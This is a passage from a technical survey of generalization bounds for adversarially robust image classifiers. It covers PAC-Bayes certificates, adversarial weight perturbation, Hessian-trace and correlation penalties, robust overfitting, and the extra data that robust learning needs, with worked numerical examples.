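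*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a doctoral thesis, proves that in some overparameterized settings every uniform-convergence bound fails to explain generalization. A linear classifier is enough to see how this can happen. Suppose each input consists of a weak signal that indicates the label and random Gaussian noise in a very large number of dimensions, and that training simply adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label of ±1. The sum contains the signal and also a trace of each training example's noise. One can choose the sizes so that the signal contributes 1 to the margin on any example, while the noise contributes the following:

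| Data | Contribution of noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | about +2 | about 3 |
| Fresh examples | 0 ± 0.2 | about 1 |
| Training examples with the noise reversed | about −2 | about −1 |

The classifier has an error rate below one in a million on fresh data, but it misclassifies every example in the reversed training set, which is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original.

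This example also affects upper bounds on risk, even though the reversed set makes the classifier look worse than it is, because the PAC-Bayes inequality works in both directions. With the same complexity term, it also guarantees that on nearly every dataset the error rate of every classifier is at most $L_\gamma(w)$ plus that term. On the reversed set the error rate is 1, and for $\gamma=0.5$, $L_\gamma(w)$ is below 0.01, so the complexity term must be at least 0.99. The term depends on the weights, not on which of the two datasets produced them, so it is just as large on the original data. The argument requires $\gamma$ to be below 1, the typical margin on fresh examples. The robust theorems include clean data as the case $\varepsilon=0$, so they have the same weakness.

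The thesis's second objection is empirical and concerns the many norm-based measures that fail to reflect that generalization improves with more training data. Xiao and colleagues note that their bound on the gap tends to zero as $n$ grows if the other factors stay fixed. But training on more data changes the weights, and the bound's numerator can grow fast enough to cancel the division by $n$.

The impossibility result concerns particular settings and doesn't prove that every bound of this kind fails for every trained network. It is also less restrictive for Gibbs classifiers. In the linear example, an analyst could centre the posterior on weights that contain only the signal and certify the resulting Gibbs classifier. A bound for the original fixed weights doesn't allow this, because the weight noise must leave their outputs nearly unchanged. Dziugaite and Roy's non-vacuous bounds likewise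 apply to a randomized network whose posterior they optimized to obtain such bounds. The thesis also develops another way to derandomize PAC-Bayes bounds, and its second part explores alternatives to uniform convergence.

### Certificates without a Lipschitz constant

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) avoids the product of spectral norms without using PAC-Bayes. It bounds distributionally robust risk, the highest expected loss under any distribution within a given distance of the training data. The usual bound on the increase in loss multiplies this distance by a Lipschitz constant, so it fails if the loss can rise infinitely steeply at some point.

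Chu measures how much the loss can rise when a training point moves by at most $t$, then takes the smallest concave function above this curve. The value of that function at the permitted distance bounds the increase in expected loss. For example, if the loss can rise by up to $\sqrt t$, the curve has infinite slope at zero, so no Lipschitz constant exists. But the curve is already concave, so an average shift of 0.01 can raise the expected loss by at most 0.1.

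Chu uses the same idea to bound how much an attack increases Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. The bound doesn't depend on the network's depth or width or on the diameter of the input space. In experiments on real data, the increase did not grow sharply with depth, width or input dimension. However, a related generalization bound in the paper relies on a distance that shrinks only as $n^{-1/N}$ for $n$ training examples with $N$-dimensional inputs. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, halving that distance would take $2^{3072}$ times as much data.

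## Training networks with robust PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound can also guide training. Mustafa and colleagues used their bound to train networks, then certified them in a separate step. Three other methods use a robust bound only for training. Each replaces a term from the bound with a quantity that requires less computation, and adds that quantity to adversarial training as a penalty. These methods aim to raise robust accuracy, which researchers then measure with attacks.

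Two of the three penalties target the way the training loss responds to noise in the weights. Let $\rho(w)$ be the average worst-case loss on the training set, and let the posterior add Gaussian noise $u$ to the trained weights $w$. Then

$$\mathbb E_u[\rho(w+u)]=\rho(w)+\big(\mathbb E_u[\rho(w+u)]-\rho(w)\big).$$

Adversarial training is already meant to minimize $\rho(w)$. The term in brackets is the sharpness of the loss, meaning its average rise when noise moves the weights. If the sharpness is small, the loss surface is flat around $w$, so the posterior can have more noise, which lowers the KL term.

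These methods do not certify the networks they train, because training replaces the true maximum with PGD and the 0-1 loss with the cross-entropy, and people deploy the fixed weights $w$ instead of the Gibbs classifier. Each method also makes approximations of its own.

### Robust overfitting

These penalties mainly target robust overfitting, the late rise in robust test error described earlier. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), under both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. This was surprising because long training barely reduces the clean accuracy of large networks.

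Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, give a typical case. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$ for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, just after the first reduction. By the end of training, the network correctly classified 84% of training images under PGD attack but only 43% of test images.

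The simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak. Rice and colleagues tried several kinds of regularization and data augmentation, and none alone did significantly better than early stopping. A new training method should therefore outperform an early-stopped network, which is harder to beat than one trained to the end.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the images. For each batch, Wu and colleagues first run ten steps of PGD on the images. They then take one gradient step on the weights to raise the batch's loss, limiting the change in each layer to a fraction $\gamma$ of that layer's norm, typically 0.5% or 1%. They compute the training gradient at the perturbed weights, apply it, and remove the perturbation. This adds about 8% to the training time.

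The PAC-Bayes argument for AWP gives every weight noise of standard deviation $\sigma=\alpha\|w\|$ and uses a prior centred at zero with the same variance. The KL term is then $1/(2\alpha^2)$ (the paper prints $1/(2\alpha)$), which doesn't depend on the weights, so only the sharpness is left to reduce. The average loss under noise is at most the maximum loss, and AWP minimizes an estimate of that maximum.

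But the constant KL term is very large. The network has about 11 million weights, so the noise vector is about $3{,}300\,\alpha$ times as long as $w$. For typical noise to fit within the 0.5% that AWP searches, $\alpha$ must be about $1.5\times10^{-6}$, which makes the KL term about $2\times10^{11}$ on a dataset of 50,000 images. Reducing the complexity term of their bound to 1 would instead require noise about 42 times as long as the weight vector, and no trained network would still work with that much noise.

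Replacing the average with a maximum also changes the results of training. Wu and colleagues tried random weight perturbations, which are closer to the term in the bound. These hardly changed robust test accuracy at relative sizes up to 0.3 and lowered it at 0.6 and above. Worst-case perturbations improved it at sizes between 0.001 and 0.01. The improvement therefore depends on a step the theorem does not require, and the bound does little to explain it.

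The improvement is well documented. With the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, AWP raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.4% to 54.7% at the end of training, and from 52.8% to 55.4% at each method's best checkpoint. Early stopping alone would therefore have achieved most of the ten-point gain, and AWP added 2.6 points beyond early stopping. With a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, the best accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.6% to 54.0%. The gain was about three points when AWP was combined with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predictions on clean and attacked images.

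### Minimizing a bound through the Hessian

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022) argue in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* that AWP is only loosely connected to its bound. They look for the posterior that minimizes the linear bound introduced earlier, in which a constant $\beta$ divides the KL term. The prior gives each weight mean zero and variance $\sigma_0^2$. The posterior is Gaussian with mean $\theta$ and a separate variance for each weight.

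The sharpness now depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. If $H_i$ is the curvature along weight $i$, noise of variance $\sigma_i^2$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12H_i\sigma_i^2$. Balancing this against the KL term gives the best variance,

$$\sigma_i^2=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{1+\beta\sigma_0^2H_i}.$$

Substituting it back and keeping only the leading term leaves a training objective in $\theta$ alone:

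$$\hat R(\theta)+\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2\beta\sigma_0^2}+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla^2\hat R(\theta),$$

where $\hat R$ is the robust training loss. The second term is ordinary weight decay. The third penalizes the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

To leading order, the best posterior variance equals $\sigma_0^2$, which Wang and colleagues set to the variance of the weights at initialization. The quadratic approximation of the loss would therefore have to remain accurate when noise with that variance is added to the trained weights, which is doubtful.

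Computing the trace for a whole network is too expensive, and the usual random estimates were too noisy for training. Wang and colleagues therefore penalize only the last layer, where the trace has a simple formula. For an attacked image with features $z$ entering that layer and predicted class probabilities $p_k$, it is

$$\|z\|^2\sum_k p_k(1-p_k).$$

With features of length 10 and two classes, this is 50 for an undecided prediction and 18 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

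To justify ignoring the other layers, they prove that the largest curvature terms in one layer are at most those of the next layer multiplied by a squared weight norm. This factor can be large. The proof also covers feedforward ReLU networks, while the main experiments use vision transformers. They also trained a three-layer network on 500 points in the plane, and penalizing only the last layer reduced the trace of the whole network almost as much as penalizing every layer.

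On ImageNet, the best penalty weight for the larger transformer was $5\times10^{-4}$. The theoretical value is $\sigma_0^2/2$, which is about $4.9\times10^{-4}$ if $\sigma_0^2$ is one over the transformer's width of 1,024. This agreement is weak evidence for the derivation, because accuracy changed little between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$.

### Penalizing correlated weights

S²O, the method of Jin and colleagues, penalizes correlations between weights. As noted earlier, the theorem behind it can't show that this tightens the bound. The route from the theorem to the penalty involves four further simplifications:

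1. The theorem contains spectral norms and determinants of correlation matrices. S²O replaces them with the sum of squared entries. Jin and colleagues prove that these quantities move together when all correlations are equal, and they check random nine-dimensional matrices by simulation.
2. It takes the covariance of the weights to be the inverse of the Hessian, a standard device called the Laplace approximation.
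3. It splits each layer's Hessian into a factor for the layer's inputs and a factor for its outputs, averages the two separately, and keeps only the inputs.
4. It applies the penalty to the last layer alone.

This leaves a penalty on the features that enter the last layer. If $a$ is the vector of features, S²O inverts the average of $aa^\top$, rescales the result to have ones on the diagonal, and sums the squared entries. Each off-diagonal entry measures how strongly two features are related once the others are taken into account. An 18-layer residual network has 512 such features, but the training batches contain 128 images, so the average over a single batch can't be inverted without some adjustment.

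The 2026 version of the paper reports how the penalty weight affects this network on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$. All figures are percentages:

| Penalty weight | Training accuracy, PGD | Test accuracy, PGD | Gap | Test accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 | 47.1 |
| 0.05 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 8.17 | 48.5 |
| 0.1 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 | 48.3 |
| 0.2 | 60.27 | 54.59 | 5.68 | 47.8 |
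| 0.3 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 | 46.5 |
| 0.4 | 58.41 | 52.92 | 5.49 | 46.7 |

A light penalty raises AutoAttack accuracy by 1.4 points. At a weight of 0.3, the gap is almost half its original size and PGD accuracy is 1.5 points higher, but AutoAttack accuracy is no better than without the penalty, so PGD results alone would have been misleading. Similarly, when Jin and colleagues added S²O to TRADES and AWP on WideResNet-34-10, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 61.1% under PGD but fell from 56.2% to 55.9% under AutoAttack. Adding S²O to TRADES without AWP raised AutoAttack accuracy on the same network from 52.7% to 54.1%. S²O makes training about 20% slower.

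Wang and colleagues compared all three penalties on vision transformers of two sizes, ViT-B and ViT-L. The figures are test accuracies under two attacks from AutoAttack, with $\varepsilon=8/255$ on the CIFAR datasets and $4/255$ on ImageNet:

| Adversarial training with | CIFAR-10, ViT-L | CIFAR-100, ViT-L | ImageNet, ViT-B | ImageNet, ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60.8 | 31.7 | 39.0 | 44.1 |
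| AWP | 62.4 | 32.6 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| S²O | 60.2 | 31.7 | 39.0 | 46.2 |
| Hessian trace | 61.7 | 32.8 | 42.2 | 48.8 |

The standard error is at most 0.5 points on CIFAR and 0.2 on ImageNet, so most of the CIFAR differences are too small to interpret. On ImageNet, the trace penalty clearly performs best, and AWP makes little difference. The developers of the trace penalty ran the comparison, although they tuned each method's own settings. Their penalty also had the least overhead, with a slowdown of about 5% and no measurable increase in memory.

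### A PAC-Bayes account of robust overfitting

Xu and Zhang use a PAC-Bayes bound to explain robust overfitting. Their posterior is the distribution of the weights after $t$ training steps that results from choosing batches at random. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights jitter around a moving centre. Xu and Zhang approximate the loss near this centre by a quadratic and the jitter by a Gaussian.

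Let $\lambda_i$ be the curvature along the $i$-th principal direction of the Hessian, $\nu_i$ the variance of the gradient noise in that direction, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\kappa$ the momentum, which is 0.9 in the experiments. If the noise and the Hessian share their principal directions, the jitter settles at the variance

$$\sigma_i^2=\frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{\nu_i}{\lambda_i\big(2-\eta\lambda_i/(1+\kappa)\big)}.$$

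Two parts of the bound depend strongly on this variance. The first, $\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i\sigma_i^2$, is the extra loss that the jitter causes. The second, $-\tfrac1{2\beta}\sum_i\ln\sigma_i^2$, comes from the KL term and grows as the posterior narrows. Xu and Zhang also track how far the centre drifts.

The formula holds only while $\lambda_i<2(1+\kappa)/\eta$, because steeper directions make training unstable. The limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01, and 3,800 at 0.001. A high learning rate therefore keeps training in flat regions. When the learning rate falls tenfold, the jitter shrinks at once, the first term drops, and robust test accuracy jumps. Training can then enter steeper regions that fit the training images better. Curvature and gradient noise grow there, so the first term rises again and test accuracy declines.

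The measurements broadly match this sequence. Xu and Zhang trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and estimated the 20 largest curvatures at every epoch. Between epochs 100 and 150, the top curvatures rose about fourfold and the gradient noise about twofold, while robust test error increased. In ordinary training, both quantities fell nearly to zero in the final stage. AWP limited the growth of both quantities, but its training loss stayed high, which suggests that it penalizes some directions too heavily. The pattern also appeared on other datasets, with TRADES, and with a wider network.

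Gradient noise may matter more than this account suggests. Multiplying the formula by $\lambda_i$ cancels the curvature from the first term, except near the stability limit. If the top curvature was within the limit of 38 at epoch 100, a fourfold rise would increase its contribution by a factor of at most 1.5, compared with a factor of two from the noise.

Other observations fit this explanation less well. The first term drops sharply again at the second learning-rate cut, yet robust test accuracy is lower in the last stage than in the one before. Larger batches have less gradient noise, which should reduce the first term and overfitting, but accuracy fell more with larger batches. Xu and Zhang attribute this to the KL term, which plays only a minor part in their explanation of the main run.

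Xu and Zhang's full bound would be useless as a certificate. With their choice of $\beta=\sqrt{50{,}000}$, a tenfold cut in the learning rate eventually adds about 0.005 to the KL part for each flat direction. The total is 0.1 for 20 directions but more than 50,000 if all 11 million directions settle. Tracking 20 directions is a fair summary only if the others barely change, which isn't true after a large cut.

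Xu and Zhang also try to prove that a low adversarial training loss requires high curvature. For small $\ell_2$ perturbations, the worst-case loss is roughly the clean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the length of the input gradient. From this they derive an extra curvature term that is never negative, and they dismiss a negative correction as negligible. But for an input with a single pixel, the correction cancels the extra term exactly. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, which the experiments use, the extra term is zero unless some component of the input gradient is exactly zero. The measured curvatures also exclude the extra term, because the estimates hold each perturbation fixed as the weights vary. The experiments support the rise in curvature well, but this proof does not explain it.

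### Does flatness predict robustness?

The main argument for flatness is that it correlates with a smaller robust generalization gap. Wu and colleagues found that the loss surface sharpened as the gap widened during training, and that flatter surfaces went with smaller gaps across several training methods. Two earlier studies had not found this correlation. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the use of adversarial examples that those studies computed once, for the original weights, and reused after changing the weights. Such examples are less effective against the new network, so its loss looks too low. Wu and colleagues found the correlation when they recomputed the attack for each new set of weights.

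But robust risk also depends on the training error, so a small gap does not guarantee low robust risk. In the same comparison, the early-stopped network had the flattest surface and the smallest gap but not the highest robust test accuracy, because it fitted the training images less well. Raising AWP's $\gamma$ to 0.02 flattened the surface further and lowered both training and test robustness.

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise reports that small weight perturbations improved the best robust accuracy somewhat, while large ones reduced it significantly. The paper argues that a network has to give up some robustness to input changes to withstand large weight changes, and that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting. The CIFAR-10 figures above support the claim about overfitting, since most of AWP's gain at the end of training disappears when both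 networks stop at their best epoch.

The last-layer formula for the Hessian trace gives two more reasons why flatness can be misleading. First, the formula doesn't contain the correct label, so the loss is equally flat around a confident prediction whether the prediction is right or wrong. Second, the trace depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Halving the features and doubling the last layer's weights divides the trace by four without changing any prediction. AWP avoids the second problem by measuring each perturbation relative to the size of the layer's weights.

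Xu and Zhang cite *Fantastic robustness measures* (Kim and colleagues, 2023) for the conclusion that no single measure reliably indicates robust generalization. They also cite *When flatness does (not) guarantee adversarial robustness* (Walter and colleagues, 2026), but they don't test their account against it. Their formula partly addresses these criticisms, because curvature affects a PAC-Bayes bound only in combination with the posterior's variance. Two equally sharp networks can therefore have different bounds if one has noisier gradients.

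## Why robust risk is harder to certify than clean risk

A robust certificate is usually well above the error that researchers measure under attack. Part of this gap reflects a real increase in error, because attacks succeed more often on new images than on training images. The rest comes from the verifier, the KL term and the use of random samples.

### Where the distance comes from

Consider an invented Gibbs classifier with 50,000 training images, a KL term of 1,000 and $\delta=0.05$. The analyst draws 10,000 random pairs of a training image and a network, runs the verifier on each pair, and accepts an extra 1% chance of failure for this sampling step. The certificate then builds up as follows:

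| Step | Error rate | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of an attack on training images | 27.0% | |
| Harmful perturbations that the attack missed | 30.0% | 3.0 |
| False alarms by the verifier | 35.0% | 5.0 |
| Correction for sampling the pairs | 36.6% | 1.6 |
| KL term and confidence term | 46.5% | 9.9 |

Suppose the true robust risk is 36%, which makes the true robust gap 6 points. A valid bound can't go below 36%, whatever the verifier or prior, except on the few samples where the guarantee fails. The last step includes the 6-point gap, so only 3.9 of its 9.9 points are slack. The false alarms and the sampling correction bring the total slack to 10.5 points.

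The comparison changes if we start from test error under attack, which would be 33% if the attack also misses 3% of new images. This figure already includes the robust gap, so the remaining 13.5 points consist of 3 points from missed perturbations and 10.5 points of slack.

The true gap between training and test error is often much larger under attack. It was 51 points for the adversarially trained VGG network on CIFAR-10, compared with 9 points for its ordinary counterpart. A larger gap also requires a larger KL term. With no training errors, the kl inverse is $1-e^{-c}$ for a budget $c$. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues had an error rate of 0% on training images and 53% on test images. A Gibbs classifier with those error rates would need a budget of at least $-\ln0.47\approx0.755$, or a KL term of about 37,700 for 50,000 images. For typical samples, no prior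 chosen without the data can give a much smaller KL term, because the theorem would then be false. The clean error rates of 0% on training images and 13% on test images require a KL term of only about 7,000.

False alarms do not arise for clean risk, since anyone can compare a prediction with its label. The KL term is also likely to be larger for a robust classifier, because weight noise that preserves clean accuracy can destroy robustness. Halving the standard deviation of the noise in both the prior and the posterior quadruples the KL term if the distance between their means stays the same. With 30% training error, increasing the KL term from 1,000 to 4,000 raises the bound from 40% to 50%.

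Sampling takes much less computation for clean error than for robust error. García-Pérez and colleagues estimated the training error of their posterior with 150,000 sampled networks. Mustafa and colleagues used 300 networks and had to run each one on 10,000 noisy copies of every image. At an error of 40% and a 1% chance of failure, the correction for sampling a finite number of networks is 0.4 percentage points with 150,000 networks and 9.4 with 300.

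### The same KL term costs more at high error

Even if a robust and a clean classifier had the same KL term, the robust certificate would usually pay more for it. With $n=50{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and a KL term of 1,000, the budget is

$$c=\frac{1{,}000+\ln(2\sqrt{50{,}000}/0.05)}{50{,}000}\approx\frac{1{,}009.1}{50{,}000}\approx0.0202.$$

This budget gives the following certificates:

| Training error | Certificate from the kl inverse | Points added | Certificate from the square-root form |
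|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0 | 10.0% |
| 2% | 6.2% | 4.2 | 12.0% |
| 10% | 17.1% | 7.1 | 20.0% |
| 30% | 39.7% | 9.7 | 40.0% |
| 50% | 59.9% | 9.9 | 60.0% |

The difference comes from the curvature of $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)$ as a function of $p$. At $p=q$ the function is zero and flat, and its second derivative there is $1/(q(1-q))$. For small budgets this gives

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\approx\frac{(p-q)^2}{2q(1-q)},\qquad p-q\approx\sqrt{2q(1-q)\,c}.$$

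An outcome that is an error with probability $q$ has variance $q(1-q)$, which is 0.0196 at 2% and 0.21 at 30%. A low error rate fluctuates little between samples, so observing 2% is strong evidence against a true rate of 10%. A rate of 30% fluctuates more, so a sample of the same size is consistent with a wider range of true rates.

The approximation gives 9.2 points at 30%, close to the exact 9.7. At 2% it gives only 2.8 points instead of the exact 4.2, because the variance nearly triples between 2% and 6%. García-Pérez and colleagues prove a closed-form formula that is never too low, $q+c+\sqrt{2qc}$, which gives a certificate of 6.9% at 2%.

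The table also shows that the kl inverse roughly halves the certificate at 2% error but hardly helps at 30%. García-Pérez and colleagues mapped which closed formula is tightest for each combination of error and budget, and the square-root form was tightest over the largest area. A better inversion formula would do little to tighten a robust certificate in that area. For the bound to add only 4.2 points at 30% error, the budget would have to fall to about 0.004, which requires either a KL term of about 190 instead of 1,000 or about five times as many images with the same KL term.

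(In relative terms the clean certificate looks worse, since it is three times the training error while the robust one is a third higher.)

### Does robust learning need more data?

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning takes more examples than ordinary learning for some distributions. When it does, a dataset of fixed size will tend to produce a higher robust risk, and every valid certificate will rise with it.

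*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* studies a Gaussian model in which the labels $y=\pm1$ are equally likely and the input is $x=y\theta^*+\text{noise}$, with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The vector $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its typical coordinate has size 1, and $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. With high probability, a linear classifier with weights $yx$ computed from a single example has a clean error of at most 1%. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack with radius $\varepsilon$ between $\tfrac14d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, averaging $yx$ over about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples achieves 1% robust error.

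Suppose $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$ and every coordinate of $\theta^*$ is 1 or −1. After one example, the score $y\,w\cdot x$ on a new input averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so clean errors are very rare. An attacker can lower the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Noise in the single example makes the average absolute weight about four times too large, so with $\varepsilon=0.25$ the attacker can lower the score by about 10,170, and the classifier does no better than guessing. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 5,380, which leaves an average of 4,620, more than three times the score's new standard deviation.

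The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm when $\sigma$ equals a certain constant times $d^{1/4}$ and $\theta^*$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian. With at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\ln d$ examples, the expected robust error is at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$. In the proof, the attacker computes the best estimate of $\theta^*$ from the training data, subtracts it from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. Given the training data, the two perturbed classes have the same distribution. With few examples, the estimate is close to zero in every coordinate, so the perturbation stays within $\varepsilon$.

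A second model shows that the number of examples needed for robustness depends on the data distribution. Each of its $d$ input coordinates is 1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern with probability slightly above one half. As in the first model, one example is enough for low clean error, but a linear classifier needs many more to be robust. However, rounding each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first needs only one example to be robust. MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images that Schmidt and colleagues needed for robust accuracy on MNIST. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

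The Gaussian result means that, with too few examples of such data, no valid PAC-Bayes bound on robust risk can be much below one half. A better prior or verifier wouldn't help, because the classifier is not robust. It is less clear how much of this carries over to photographs. With $d=3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$, the factor $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is only about 3.5, up to an unspecified constant, so the model doesn't by itself explain a gap of about 50 points with 50,000 images. More direct evidence comes from experiments on the house-number dataset SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy there levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy.

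### Dimension dependence in linear classifiers and networks

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, ask how much an attack enlarges the capacity of a whole class of classifiers. They take linear classifiers with $\|w\|_p\le W$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $\varepsilon$. Let $\mathfrak R$ be the Rademacher complexity of the clean scores on $n$ inputs and $\mathfrak R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ that of the worst-case scores. With $1/p+1/q=1$ and a constant $a$ between 0 and 1,

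$$\max\!\Big(\mathfrak R,\ a\,\varepsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big)\le\mathfrak R_{\mathrm{adv}}\le\mathfrak R+\varepsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The attacker lowers every score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and $\|w\|_1$ can be as large as $d^{1/q}W$. A limit on the Euclidean norm ($p=2$) therefore leaves a factor of $\sqrt d$, while a limit on the $\ell_1$ norm removes the dependence on dimension. In experiments on MNIST, penalizing the $\ell_1$ norm reduced the gap between training and test performance under attack. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to perturbations in any $\ell_p$ norm and determines when the extra dimension term appears.

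Khim and Loh's bound for linear classifiers has a term of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$ with no explicit dependence on the dimension $d$. This is compatible with the $\sqrt d$ dependence above, because the term includes a separate bound on the norm that the attacker exploits, which is $\|w\|_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Bounding only the Euclidean norm brings back the factor of $\sqrt d$.

The factor also matters less when compared with the clean complexity. For images, $\mathfrak R$ grows with $\sqrt d$ too, because an image with more pixels has a larger norm. If the typical pixel value is 0.5 and $\varepsilon=8/255$, the attack term for $p=2$ is only about 6% of the usual upper bound on the clean complexity.

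For ReLU networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms with a product of at most $r$, Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity under attack is at least a constant times $r\big(\|X\|_F/n+\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}\big)$, where $X$ is the matrix of inputs. They compare this with a clean upper bound that depends only logarithmically on the dimension, although that bound also assumes a limit on a second norm of each weight matrix and contains $\|X\|_F$.

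These lower bounds concern the largest gap over a whole class, so the classifier that training finds may still have a small gap. They are also consistent with the PAC-Bayes theorem for the worst-case loss. The dimension doesn't appear explicitly in that theorem's formula, but it can still enter through the KL term, because an attacker benefits from noise in many weights at once.

### Classes that only a vote can learn robustly

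A learner that must return a member of a given class sometimes can't learn that class robustly. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* proves this with a class of VC dimension 1.

The construction uses $3m$ inputs with non-overlapping perturbation balls, all labelled +1. Each classifier in the class answers −1 at a single point in each of $m$ balls and +1 everywhere else, and no two classifiers answer −1 at the same point. Suppose the data come equally from the $2m$ inputs on which one particular classifier is robust. A learner who has seen $m$ of them can choose a classifier that is robust on those $m$, but the $m$ inputs on which that classifier is not robust must then be among the $2m$ the learner has not seen. Half of the unseen inputs can appear in new data, and the learner can't tell which half, so on average its classifier is wrong on a quarter of new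 examples under attack. The theorem combines such classes for every $m$, so no sample is large enough.

A PAC-Bayes bound handles this example correctly. With a uniform prior over the roughly $e^{1.9m}$ classifiers, choosing a single one gives a KL term of about $1.9m$. After division by the $m$ examples, the complexity term is at least 1.9, so the bound is at least 0.85 even with no training errors.

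A majority vote over any three of the classifiers is perfectly robust, because no perturbation makes two of them wrong. The learner only has to return a predictor outside the class, such as this vote. Two papers from 2026 show that voting works in general, with no more data than clean learning needs in the worst case. If a class has VC dimension $v$ and contains a perfectly robust classifier, Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner needs on the order of $(v+\ln(1/\delta))/\eta$ examples to reach robust error $\eta$, for any perturbation sets. It minimizes robust training error on many random subsets of the data, each of which keeps every example with probability one half, and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) obtains the same rate with samples drawn with replacement. The sample size in the earlier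 guarantee could grow exponentially with $v$.

This doesn't conflict with the Gaussian model, where robust learning needs more data than clean learning. The 2026 results cover the hardest distribution for each class. For linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions, they allow on the order of $d$ examples, which is more than the $\sqrt d$ that robust learning needs in the Gaussian model. Clean learning needs few examples in that model because the distribution is easy to learn.

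Montasser compares two averages over the classifiers that such training produces. The first is the average robust risk of a single classifier, and for some classes it stays above a constant however much data there is. The second is the largest share of classifiers that one perturbation can fool, averaged over new examples. It falls roughly as $v/n$, and the vote's robust risk is at most twice this average. A PAC-Bayes bound that uses each classifier's own worst-case loss limits the first average, so it could never certify the robustness of these classifiers' vote.

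Real networks are probably less extreme. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that a learner can succeed within the class if a second class, built from the regions near the decision boundaries, also has finite VC dimension. The paper suggests that most natural classes meet this condition. Networks trained on the same data also tend to fail on the same perturbations, so taking a vote among them helps less than in the example.

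The positive results don't give useful certificates for deep networks either. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof allows up to $60v$ robust errors when each training example is left out in turn, where $v$ is the VC dimension. With $v=1{,}000$, this limit is uninformative below 60,000 examples, and Yin and colleagues note that a model's VC dimension usually depends on its number of parameters. The method also assumes that robust training error is minimized exactly, but adversarial training only does this approximately.

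### Priors trained on part of the data

The KL term is the easiest part of the bound to reduce. An analyst can train the prior on one part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. The posterior may use all the data.

For example, suppose training moves the weights a distance of 10 from their random starting point, and the weights tolerate noise of standard deviation 0.1. The KL term is $10^2/(2\cdot0.1^2)=5{,}000$, and with 50,000 images a training error of 30% certifies a risk of at most 52%. Training the prior on half the images leaves only 25,000 for the bound. But if the posterior then ends up a distance of 1 from the prior, the KL term falls to 50, and the same training error certifies a risk of at most 33%.

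The improvement has a simple limit. If the posterior doesn't move at all, the KL term is zero and the 25,000 images act as a held-out test set for the prior. García-Pérez and colleagues had this limit in mind when they likened earlier CIFAR-10 results to a train-test split. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) tests the idea by comparing published PAC-Bayes bounds with ordinary held-out bounds for the network at the prior's centre. These are its clean results for CIFAR-10, at 96.5% confidence:

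| Layers | Data used for the prior | PAC-Bayes bound | Held-out bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 0.290 | 0.258 | 0.252 |
| 9 | 70% | 0.238 | 0.225 | 0.217 |
| 13 | 50% | 0.213 | 0.197 | 0.191 |
| 13 | 70% | 0.176 | 0.165 | 0.158 |
| 15 | 50% | 0.195 | 0.174 | 0.169 |
| 15 | 70% | 0.167 | 0.156 | 0.149 |

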